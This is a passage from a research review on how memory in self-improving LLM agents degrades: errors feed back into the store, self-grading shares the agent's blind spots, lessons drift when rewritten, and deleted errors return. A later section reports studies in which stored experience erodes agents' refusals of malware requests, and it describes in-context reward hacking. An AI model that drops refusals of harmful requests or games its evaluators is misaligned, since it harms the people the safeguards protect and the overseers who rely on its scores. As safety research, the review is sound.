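The error rate starts at 10 per cent, reaches 20 per cent only after about 550 tasks, and is about 24 per cent after 2,400. A trial of 100 tasks would make memory look like a clear success.

The model assumes that every output is either right or wrong, the chance of retrieving a wrong record equals its share of the store, error rates never change, and nothing is deleted. In practice, errors tend to cluster around hard tasks, so the agent is more likely to retrieve a wrong record on a task it would have failed anyway. This reduces the average harm, but it may also keep the agent from ever improving on those tasks.

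### Tests on newer models

Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are also old by now, and found similar trends. Those runs left out the add-all rule, so the evidence that storing everything does damage comes only from GPT-4o-mini. No one appears to have repeated the full study on models from 2026, though several newer studies cover parts of it.

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) found in *The Compliance Trap* that newer models still follow bad records. They gave agents on simulated websites short written advice that was plausible but wrong for the task. Across five models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 families, the first action followed the advice in 63 to 72 per cent of cases. When Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice, it succeeded on 23.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 49.0 per cent on the same tasks without it. The smallest Gemma model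 lost only about two points because it rarely succeeded on such tasks even without the advice, so the possible loss was larger for more capable models. However, the researchers wrote the advice themselves and chose 77 tasks whose outcome was already known to change with memory on one of the two Qwen models. The results do not show how often bad records would arise in normal use.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found that agents can benefit from storing their own work. They tested three newer open models on household tasks, online shopping and school-level science. Over ten rounds, the agents stored their full records from training tasks, each with its outcome. On new tasks, these agents beat agents without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and average success rose from 40.6 to 53.5 per cent. Two differences help explain why these results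 differ from the medical and driving results. The study compared these agents with agents that had no records, which are easier to beat than agents with prepared examples. The records also included outcomes, so agents could distinguish failed attempts from good examples. The study is mainly about errors that return through rewritten lessons, which the next section covers.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole loop. Its agent turned 1,534 questions into database queries. For each one, the agent retrieved the four most similar past cases with their grades, wrote a query, graded it without seeing the correct answer, and stored the new case with its grade. The agent's error rate was 32 per cent when none of the retrieved cases contained a wrong query graded as correct, and 61 per cent when all four did.

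They fitted the same kind of model as the one above, with measured values instead of invented ones. Here $q$ is the share of wrong queries among those the agent had graded as correct. The fitted error rate was $E(q) = 0.32 + 0.38q$, and the agent approved 76 per cent of its wrong queries and 90 per cent of its right ones. The store should therefore settle where

$$q = \frac{0.76\,E(q)}{0.76\,E(q) + 0.90\,(1 - E(q))}$$

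The solution is 0.45, close to the observed share of 0.42. If retrieved errors had no effect on new queries, the predicted share would be only 0.28. This supports a feedback loop but doesn't prove that retrieved errors caused all of the extra failures, because a confusing database can make a new question hard and also fill the store with wrong answers to similar questions. The link between retrieved errors and new failures held within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, so difficulty level alone doesn't explain it.

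Even with so many wrong cases in its store, the agent scored 54.0 per cent, slightly above the 52.4 per cent for an agent without memory. On the fitted line, memory would stop helping once about 41 per cent of the retrieved cases were wrong but approved, and the actual average was 34 per cent.

### Judging success without ground truth

Benchmarks come with correct answers, and using them to filter what agents store can be very effective. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), agents store only their own successful attempts, and the gains are equivalent to giving an ordinary agent two or three tries at each task. In normal use, an agent usually has no answer key when it writes to its store. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) defines a store's contamination rate as the share of its entries that are false, which corresponds to $q$ in the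 model above. According to the paper, one would have to estimate this rate by audit or human review outside a benchmark.

Many systems instead rely on a language model's judgment. A-Mem and Mem0, two 2025 memory systems, leave the choice of what to store entirely to the model, according to *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026). In *ReasoningBank* (2025), an agent draws lessons from both successes and failures, and the model that did the task also judges whether it succeeded. When *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) tested this method, the model judged its attempt using only the request and the visible record of its actions.

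The environment can provide better evidence. In *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a verifier model sees program exit codes, public test results, tool errors and confirmation messages, but no hidden answers. It rates whether the task was completed, whether the evidence is consistent, whether the actions were valid and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. Records with a high rating and high confidence become active. The system rejects the others, keeps them as provisional or stores them as warnings. Across four models and four benchmarks, the full system outperformed ReasoningBank in every case, by at most 7.9 points. The filter accounts for only part of this gain, because the full system also changes how records are ranked, merged and retired. A version with the filter alone still outperformed ReasoningBank in most cases.

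Asadolahi and colleagues used a simpler check that involved no model. It flagged any query that crashed, timed out, gave inconsistent results, returned nothing, or searched for a name that did not appear in the question. A name missing from the question suggests that the agent had copied it from an old case. The check missed many wrong queries, but 90 per cent of the queries it flagged were wrong. The agent kept the flagged cases and marked them as wrong, which raised accuracy from 54.0 to 56.9 per cent, averaged over two runs.

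A check that misses many errors can still help if it is usually right when it does flag something. Let $g$ be the average gain from marking down a wrong record and $h$ the average loss from marking down a right one. If a share $\rho$ of flagged records is wrong, the expected effect per flag is $\rho g - (1-\rho)h$, which is positive when

$$\rho > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

If the gain and the loss are equal, anything above 50 per cent is enough.

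### When the same model acts and judges

A model that makes a mistake because it believes something false is likely to approve the result for the same reason. Asadolahi and colleagues asked models factual questions and then had them grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31 per cent of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 per cent. The questions were hard, so even a moderate approval rate meant that most of the stored answers were wrong. Of 300 answers by Claude Haiku 4.5, the model approved 144, of which only 15 were correct.

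An obvious remedy is to have another model judge the answers. The researchers tried this on the same 300 answers and lowered the stored grade of any answer the new judge doubted. The table shows how well each judge's scores tracked the truth, how closely its errors matched those of the original self-grades, and how well the stored grades tracked the truth after the correction. Before any correction, the figure for the stored grades was 0.22.

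| Judge | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with self-grading errors | Stored grades' correlation with truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to be critical | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Judge that looks up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

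Using a larger model from another company as the judge helped only a little, and so did using a panel. When all three GPT-5.4 models agreed, they were right 21 per cent of the time. The judge that could look up evidence did far better. Part of the correlation between errors is built into the measure, since a judge can wrongly approve only a wrong answer and wrongly reject only a right one. But the judges without outside evidence were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a problem whatever causes their errors. The test covers one set of factual answers, and models may judge better on tasks where mistakes are easier to see.

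Shared blind spots are worse in a feedback loop than in a single test. Suppose the invented agent's judge still stores only a quarter of the errors made after retrieving a right record, but always accepts the result as correct and stores it when the agent has followed a wrong record. The share of wrong records then settles at about 15.5 per cent instead of 3.4, and the error rate at 20.8 per cent, slightly worse than with no memory. Someone who tested this judge only on an agent with a clean store would find that it caught three quarters of errors and expect memory to help.

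Even a fully accurate check of whether a task succeeded would let some false entries through. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a software call always fails with a certain setting. The agent then avoids the call, completes its tasks in other ways and never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. A filter that checked only for task success would also have stored Agent A's note about the slow test, because A completed its documentation change correctly.

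## Drift when memories are summarised and rewritten

The filters in the previous section determine which episodes an agent keeps. Many systems also rewrite their stored memories, and rewriting can make an accurate memory wrong.

Consolidation saves space, since raw records grow with every task. Raw records also mix a reusable method with the details of one occasion, so a short rule can be easier to find and apply, as Wang and colleagues note. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) adds that a system can consolidate before any request arrives, so the same computation can serve many later requests. Consolidation prompts can push the model towards brevity. One prompt in *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) instructs the model to write concise lessons as high-level principles, and lets it confirm, remove or edit any existing rule.

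### How a lesson loses its conditions

Suppose agent A's program had kept a full record of the documentation task. The record would show that A changed only documentation, that the slow test covers code, and that A skipped the test for that reason. A model might then rewrite it in three steps:

1. After the task, it writes: "The slow test does not cover documentation, so skip it for documentation changes."
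2. A week later, it merges this with a lesson from an agent that skipped a slow formatting check after a small edit: "Skip slow tests for documentation and other small changes."
3. When the store nears its size limit, it shortens the entry: "Skip slow tests for small changes."

Agent B is making a one-line change to the code and now has a rule to skip the test. Each rewrite fairly summarised the text the model was given. But at the last step the model had only the previous version, so it could not restore the original reason. The rule also seems relevant to more tasks than before, so the program will retrieve it more often.

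Small losses accumulate when memories are rewritten repeatedly. If a condition has a hypothetical 95 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) measured how often updates go wrong by using GPT-4o-mini to compare memory stores before and after each update. The paper's own method, which trains a model to consolidate memories and verifies its updates, had the lowest error rates. It still left out something important in 8.08 per cent of updates, but distorted a fact in only 0.14 per cent and invented one in 0.01 per cent. If omissions occurred independently, about 81 per cent of stores would have at least one after twenty updates. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o-mini is an older, small model.

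### Drift in facts, procedures and goals

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of drift. *Semantic drift* affects facts. In the paper's example, successive summaries turn a user's statement "I like mild spicy food" into "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. *Procedural drift* affects skills. An agent that once found a convoluted workaround for a simple software call may store it as the standard method and stop looking for a better one. In *goal drift*, the agent's behaviour shifts away from its original instructions as biases build up in its memory. Summaries can also carry an attitude, such as hostility between agents, which a later section covers.

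They propose measuring semantic drift with an embedding model, a program that turns text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings usually point in similar directions. Let $M_T$ be the store after $T$ updates, $K$ a reference text and $E$ the embedding model. The drift is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\delta(M_T, K) = 1 - \frac{E(M_T)\cdot E(K)}{\lVert E(M_T)\rVert\,\lVert E(K)\rVert}$$

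It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The measure needs a fixed reference because small changes between successive versions can add up. If each rewrite turns the vector by 10 degrees in the same direction, each version is at a cosine distance of only 0.015 from the one before. After nine rewrites, the vector has turned 90 degrees and its distance from the original is 1.

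The reference must also be correct. Lam and colleagues define $K$ as the truth, and suggest approximating it with a log of raw observations that nobody can edit. If the log contains a false observation, a summary that repeats it will score better than one that corrects it. If a user moves house and the log does not yet include the new address, a correct update will look like drift. Even with a good log, a low score is only weak evidence that the summary has not drifted, because "Skip the test for documentation changes" and "skip the test" may have similar vectors, although agent B would act on them differently.

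Lam and colleagues also recommend correcting the store against the log at regular intervals. If each update adds at most $\epsilon$ to the distance from the truth, $T$ updates add at most $T\epsilon$. Correcting every $N$ updates limits the distance to $N\epsilon$ plus any error the correction leaves. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 1 after a hundred uncorrected updates, but 0.1 plus that remaining error with a correction every ten. This holds only if $\epsilon$ refers to distance from the truth. Distances between successive versions don't add up this way. In the example, nine steps of 0.015 come to about 0.14, but the total distance was 1. The result also assumes that the correction works, and the paper has no experiments to test it.

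### Puzzles with the answers supplied

The most detailed experiments on repeated rewriting are by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Their generator builds each puzzle from one of six ways of selecting objects in a grid, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and one of seven ways of changing them, such as recolouring or mirroring, so the experimenters can tell when a model has merged lessons from different types of puzzle. They also gave the model correct solutions to consolidate, so errors in the stored memories could not be due to incorrect solutions.

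One test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. When the model turned all 19 solutions into lessons in one pass, it still solved 18 of the puzzles according to the text, or all 19 according to a chart. When it updated its lessons after every puzzle, it solved only 10 of 19 (52.6 per cent) by the tenth round. The paper's abstract states that GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of these problems, but the introduction gives a failure rate of 46 per cent and the body gives an accuracy of 54 per cent. The count of 10 out of 19 is closer to the body's figure.

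Ten repeats of the experiment confirmed that step-by-step updating was worse, but the difference was smaller. Accuracy averaged 70.0 per cent with one pass and 55.8 per cent with step-by-step updates. The repeats don't include a new score without memory for these 19 puzzles, so some of the original fall from 100 per cent may come from having picked puzzles that the model happened to solve.

A wider set of 33 puzzles does have a baseline without memory, in which GPT-5.4 had solved each puzzle in at least five of ten runs.

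| Condition | Average accuracy (%) | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5 | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1 | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5 | 20 |

After one round, the model's average score had barely changed, but it could no longer solve a third of the puzzles in any run. It solved the other 22 about 83 per cent of the time. The average alone would not show that the lessons had made the model reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others.

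### Why the lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes: the model groups episodes wrongly, omits the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fits the lesson too closely to the examples it has seen.

GPT-5.4 could sort the puzzles by type, but it needed time. When it was free to keep raw solutions, its store covered all six types only after it had seen 568 of them. It often combined solutions from different types when it had to write lessons after every eight puzzles. On household tasks, lessons were also worse when an update mixed several kinds of task than when it covered only one.

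Lessons can interfere with similar tasks when they no longer include the conditions under which they apply. A lesson about picking up an object and putting it somewhere can mislead an agent that has to clean the object first. In another test, GPT-5.4-mini worked through 15 science tasks in sequence, using either a store that combined lessons from all tasks so far or one that held lessons from the current task only. Its total score was 203 points lower with the combined store. A model acting as judge found that overgeneralised entries were added to the combined store at about five times the rate of the other, and useless entries at about twenty times the rate. One entry in a store of science lessons contains advice to use "the exact color ingredients" for some paint-mixing tasks, but doesn't include the names of the colours or the tasks.

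The model overfitted when the puzzles were too similar. After repeated updates on a single type of puzzle, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. One stored lesson shows how this could happen: turn every object in the left half of the grid one colour and copy the right half unchanged. This works for a recolouring puzzle, but the generator can combine the same layout with any of six other changes.

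A single bad lesson can lower an agent's success rate. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking to the next page when it should have bought the item. Deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

### Which part of the update does the damage

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 a stream of 400 puzzles, had it update its lessons after each one, and tested it on 50 new puzzles. They compared several restrictions on what the model could see or change during each update.

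| Store | Accuracy after 400 puzzles (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6 |
| Lessons, with rewriting allowed | 43.2 |
| Lessons, additions only | 50.0 |
| Lessons, additions and deletions | 64.0 |
| Lessons, additions only, earlier lessons hidden during updates | 70.0 |
| Raw solutions | 76.6 |

Even the worst store was slightly better than none, so the losses on the 19 puzzles don't show that consolidation always makes an agent worse than it was without memory. But the raw solutions helped the model far more than its own lessons about them did.

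In this run, Zhang and colleagues gained 6.8 points by banning rewriting in place and another 20 by hiding the earlier lessons. These gains suggest that showing the model its earlier lessons did more damage than rewriting, which they call the most damaging step. The old lessons appear to have influenced how the model interpreted new evidence. When the model updated after every eight puzzles, hiding the earlier lessons did not help, perhaps because a mistake had fewer chances to influence the next update. The restricted versions have no error bars, so small differences between them may be noise.

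Larger updates improved accuracy, which was 59.0 per cent after 400 puzzles with updates of 32 puzzles and rewriting allowed. Letting the model choose between keeping a solution and turning it into a lesson helped less dependably. The abstract reports that this choice doubled accuracy, but in the ten-run averages after 400 puzzles it helped only with single-puzzle updates, where accuracy was 49.0 per cent with the choice and 43.2 per cent without it. With updates of eight or 32 puzzles, the model did better when it had to consolidate.

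### Agents that managed their own memory

Zhang and colleagues tested whether stronger models avoid these problems when they can inspect, revise and delete anything in their memory. They ran each model at its highest reasoning setting in OpenCode, a general coding agent, and gave it the same 50 test puzzles.

| Model | No memory (%) | Peak (%) | Step at peak | Step 400 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
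| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ended below their scores without memory, GLM returned to its starting score, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain. Each puzzle is worth two points, so GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its baseline. Measuring the decline from the best of several noisy scores also makes it look larger. GPT-5.5's ten-point drop below its baseline avoids this bias but amounts to only five puzzles.

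Input length does not explain the decline, since padding the input with up to about 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points. With a store that had already degraded, a prompt chosen by automatic search raised accuracy from 47.9 to 66.3 per cent. But part of that gain came from the prompt's instruction to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore them when they conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

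### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a bad rule may not end its influence. Suppose agent B follows the rule "skip slow tests for small changes" on five tasks, all of which happen to turn out well. If someone then deletes the rule, the five records remain, and each shows a successful code change made without the slow tests. The next time the model consolidates its memory, it may infer from these records that the tests are unnecessary and write much the same rule again.

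Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. It differs from ordinary error propagation because the behaviour that a bad entry caused becomes evidence for a new entry. The new entry can then remain after the old one is deleted, unless someone also finds the new entry and the records behind it.

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores episodes and outcomes but no rules. Before each task, it looks at how similar tasks went and does one of four things: shows the agent the raw records, extracts useful actions from successes, drafts a plan from successes, or writes warnings based on failures. It discards any guidance it writes after the task. In an invented example, the agent has to heat an egg. Earlier attempts failed because the agent had not picked up the food, had put it on the table before heating it, or had searched cupboards for a microwave that was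 in plain view. The model turns these failures into three warnings, the agent completes the task, and the system stores only the record and its outcome.

The experiment from the previous section, which compared stored episodes with no memory, also tested stored rules, episodes and rules together, and temporary guidance. Each round had 50 training tasks, and the final tests covered 134 new household tasks, 100 shopping tasks and 60 science tasks. Success rates are averages over three runs.

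| Model and tasks | Stored episodes (%) | Stored rules (%) | Both (%) | Temporary guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, science | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
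| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, household | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, shopping | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, science | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Temporary guidance scored highest in seven of the nine combinations, counting four other agent methods that the table leaves out. Both exceptions were with Gemma. Reflexion scored 98.0 per cent on the household tasks, and storing both episodes and rules came first on the science tasks, though its lead was smaller than the variation in the scores for temporary guidance.

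These comparisons mix the effect of discarding guidance with the effect of choosing it well. A closer test used the same guidance for the current task and then either discarded it or stored it for later. Discarding it was better in all four cases, by 28.0 points on household tasks and 12.3 on shopping with Llama, and by 3.3 and 6.7 points respectively with Qwen. The results don't distinguish between harm from old errors producing new ones and harm from agents retrieving guidance written for a different task.

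### The evidence for regeneration

To look for error reproduction directly, Wang and colleagues traced each later rule to its parent rules, which were those in the agent's context during the episodes the model used to write it. They flagged a rule if success was at least five points lower on test tasks where the agent had retrieved it. In most of the six settings, a later rule was more likely to be flagged if at least one of its parent rules was. The largest difference was 55 points, for Llama on household tasks.

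Task difficulty could explain this pattern without any inherited error, as with the database questions in the previous section. The agent will retrieve rules about a hard type of task mostly when it is likely to fail, so the old rule and the new one could both receive a flag even if they are correct. The paper acknowledges this and does not claim to have shown a cause. It also says the totals have not been checked against the original logs, and it gives no group sizes.

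The appendix has two controlled studies, but neither tests regeneration. In one, Qwen attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps. It succeeded on 23 per cent without stored skills, 40 per cent with correct ones and 20 per cent with incorrect ones. With incorrect skills, it completed only about one task fewer than with none. The skills stayed fixed, so the study measured their immediate effect.

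In the other study, GPT-5.5 checked new skills before they entered a store for shopping tasks. This raised the success rate of an agent with stored rules from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. Adding the approved skills to an agent with temporary guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. Even skills that pass a check can therefore reduce an agent's success. However, this layer stayed frozen too and could not produce new rules.

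A direct test would be to plant a false rule, let the agent act on it, delete the rule, and ask a model to write rules from the resulting episodes. The control would be the same tasks without the planted rule. Until someone runs such a test, error reproduction remains a plausible mechanism with suggestive support. Anti-Persistence would not rule out error reproduction, because temporary guidance can influence an episode that the agent stores and later learns from.

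### The costs of keeping raw episodes

Both teams recommend keeping episodes as the main evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that separate episode records were often at least as useful as lessons that combined many episodes. On household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time without memory, 91.1 per cent with all the records and 75.3 per cent with the best of three consolidation methods. The records were themselves summaries, but each covered only one episode, so keeping episodes separate may matter more than keeping their full text.

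A store of episodes grows with every task and eventually exceeds what a model can read at once, so the program has to choose which episodes to include. Wang and colleagues found that five records worked better than one or ten for Qwen. Going from five records to ten reduced success from 96.0 to 91.3 per cent on household tasks and from 54.0 to 48.7 per cent on shopping. Temporary guidance needed about as many model calls per task as stored episodes, 9.3 against 9.5 on average, because shorter attempts made up for the extra writing. These call counts don't measure the length of the inputs or the storage required.

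Raw episodes can also contain names, messages and file contents that a short rule would leave out. Lam and colleagues warn that agents serving several users may retrieve one person's session for another, and they propose checking access rights before any stored text reaches the model. Consolidation can also preserve private details in long-term memory, so summaries are not automatically safer. But the uneditable log that Lam and colleagues recommend for correcting drift would make it hard to delete a user's data on request.

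Episodes may also transfer less well to new kinds of task. Ferraz and colleagues' agent, described earlier, gained little on hard tasks from records of easy ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent will eventually need general lessons, because raw histories are difficult to recombine. In Wang and colleagues' own results, agents scored an average of 6.4 points higher with guidance written from episodes than with the episodes alone. An agent that rewrites the same guidance for every similar task also loses the benefit of reusing a rule that has already proved reliable.

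### When consolidation helps

Consolidated lessons help in some systems, particularly when they keep their detail. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, the researchers first asked for a small set of highly relevant rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced twelve, which read well and raised its success rate by 2.9 points. Its full set of 191 guidelines produced the 9.5-point gain mentioned earlier, and sets of intermediate size produced gains in between. Of the 191, 144 came from a single episode each, so a summariser looking for common patterns would probably have discarded them. Yet twelve rules raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate by 4.1 points. The researchers did not report a run of that model with its full set, so it is unclear whether the short list reduced its gain.

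Zhang and colleagues also found cases where lessons worked better than episodes. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74 per cent with ACE, a method that maintains a growing playbook, and between 59 and 70 per cent with the various sets of episode records.

The system in Xu, Yang and colleagues' *Memory as Belief* (2026) writes lessons from several attempts at a task, then uses a small trained model to estimate afresh how useful each lesson will be for the task at hand. It combines the chosen lessons into temporary guidance before the agent acts. Afterwards, it repeats the task with each retrieved lesson left out in turn and uses the results to improve later estimates. Across five reasoning and coding benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 48.24 to 53.44 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 48.56 to 54.57 per cent with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Some other memory methods did worse than no memory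 on the DeepSeek model.

Unlike the failing stores in the puzzle experiments, this system updates its estimate of a lesson's usefulness without repeatedly rewriting the text. It needs extra attempts and a grader that can check whether each answer is correct, which many agents do not have. Training also changes the estimator's weights, although the model doing the tasks stays fixed.

Other designs try to protect the details that rewriting tends to remove. The consolidation prompt in *Use and Disuse* (2026) has the model make the story of past events less detailed each time but carry established knowledge forward without shortening it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) stores each lesson with supporting evidence and a statement of when it applies and when it does not. For agent A's note, that statement could be just "documentation changes, not code".

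## Loss of refusals and learned shortcuts from ordinary experience

The errors described in the last two sections made agents less accurate. Stored experience can also weaken behaviour that developers deliberately trained into a model, such as refusing to write malware. This can happen without an attacker, and each stored entry can look harmless by itself.

Agents that learn from stored experience may refuse less often partly because ordinary work rarely calls for a refusal. Suppose a coding agent handles 1,000 requests, including two for malware. It refuses those two, completes 900 of the others, and stores only completed tasks. Its store then has 900 examples of doing what the user asked and none of refusing. Agents tend to copy similar past records, and they may copy the habit of complying along with the code.

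Another reason is that a good rating reinforces whatever the agent did before it. If customers give their highest ratings after refunds, an agent that stores its ratings can learn to offer refunds to people who aren't entitled to them.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, give a formula for the usual storage rule. In the notation used earlier, it is

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \cup \{e_t : r_t > \delta\}$$

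where $r_t$ is the score for the task and $\delta$ is the score an episode must exceed to count as a success. The agent stores every successful episode, however it succeeded. Nothing in the rule checks whether the agent was honest, protected private data or should have refused.

### Refusals after three rounds of coding

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *misevolution* for unintended harmful changes in agents that improve themselves. One test used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as the fixed model. The agent spent three rounds on 50 ordinary software problems. In a separate comparison on 50 such problems, its success rate rose from 46 to 60 per cent after this process.

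The researchers then put the agent's final memory into its prompt and asked it for malicious code, using the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen, which cover eight kinds of malware. GPT-4o scored the replies. They also tested an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, with the memory mechanism of another system, AgentNet, after it had worked on short programming exercises.

| Model and condition | Requests refused (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
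|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, no memory | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, with memory | 54.4 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, with memory and a caution | 66.9 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no memory | 46.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with memory | 11.9 | 75.0 |

When the larger model answered each request once, its refusals fell from 159 to 87 and successful attacks rose from one to 33. The other 40 replies were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The judge's scale has intermediate scores for code that is irrelevant, incomplete or not good enough to work as malware.

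The agent received its memory with every request, whether or not the entries related to malware. A system that retrieves only entries similar to the request might show a smaller effect, because a request for a virus has little in common with a bug report.

### Memory contents or the surrounding prompt

Without memory, SE-Agent's instructions were a single line telling it that it was a helpful coding assistant. In the memory condition, the prompt also told it to learn from successful tasks and use their strategies to complete the current one, and then listed the memories. Adding memory therefore also made the instructions longer and more focused on finishing the task. Shao and colleagues report no run with the same instructions and an empty or neutral memory, so part of the 45-point fall in refusals may come from the changed instructions rather than the memories.

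Their own results show that set-up alone can matter. Before gaining any experience, Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3 per cent of the RedCode-Gen requests in the AgentNet test, but 36.3 per cent in another test that started from a different set-up. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports a larger difference for a recent model, GPT-6-Luna, which explicitly refused 46.0 per cent of harmful requests when used directly and 8.7 per cent inside an agent program called DrugAgent. Attack success also fell, from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent, because an answer can fail to help an attacker without containing a refusal. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, by contrast, successful attacks rose as refusals fell.

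A longer input does not always reduce refusals. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that padding the context changed agents' refusal rates unpredictably and raised them for some models. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the share of false-premise questions that Claude Haiku declined to answer rose from zero with a 2,000-token context to 89.6 per cent with a 128,000-token context. Declining a misleading question is different from refusing a harmful request, but this result also suggests that length alone would not explain the loss of refusals.

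*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) provides better evidence on the effect of memory contents, because it varied the kind of experience that agents could retrieve during simulated household tasks. Attacks succeeded least often when agents could retrieve only records of refusals, but these agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. Records of carrying out tasks made agents less safe, and a mixture of the two gave results in between. The pattern held for all the models tested.

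Removing the memory also lowered attack success substantially in *MemEvoBench* (2026). But the researchers built that memory to represent a store that had already gone wrong, and their benchmark includes contaminated entries and biased feedback, so this result is weaker evidence about harmless experience.

### Access to Wikipedia and the web

Retrieval can reduce refusals even when the agent stores nothing. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared standalone models with agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. The table gives refusal rates for harmful requests from two benchmarks, XSTest and SafeArena. The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards.

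| Model | XSTest: alone (%) | XSTest: Wikipedia (%) | XSTest: with safety prompt (%) | SafeArena: alone (%) | SafeArena: Wikipedia (%) | SafeArena: with safety prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96 | 68 | 84 | 90 | 62 | 68 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 98 | 86 | 97 | 82 | 65 | 75 |
| Gemma3-4B | 98 | 79 | 83 | 88 | 63 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 81 | 87 | 86 | 57 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 85 | 76 | 75 | 68 | 70 |

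Every model refused less often with access to Wikipedia. The safety prompt usually restored some of the lost refusals, but it made GPT-4o-mini refuse even less often on XSTest. All five models are small and old by current standards. Yu and colleagues also found that safety declined in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters.

With LLaMA, a single retrieved document caused most of the change. Running more searches and retrieving more documents added little, and finding more relevant documents did not restore the model's earlier behaviour. On 250 harmless requests, the scores with and without web access did not differ significantly.

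Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may shift the model from judging a request to summarising information, and that instructions to search and answer may override safety training. Their main comparison cannot separate these explanations because turning a model into an agent both changed its instructions and added retrieved text.

### Shortcuts learned from ratings

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what the measure is meant to represent. It usually arises during training. When a fixed model does it in response to feedback in its context, researchers call it *in-context reward hacking*. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code generation, credits this idea to 2024 work by Pan and colleagues and by McKee-Reid and colleagues.

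*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied a model that repeatedly revised its output to raise its score from an evaluator. In such a loop, the scores can keep rising while users find the work no better, or even worse. The problem was milder with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, which suggested that stronger models might be less prone to it. But the *COBALT* experiments found that even the latest models often had the same problem when some of the tests for their code were wrong. The feedback in these experiments concerned the task at hand, whereas a memory store can carry a shortcut into later tasks.

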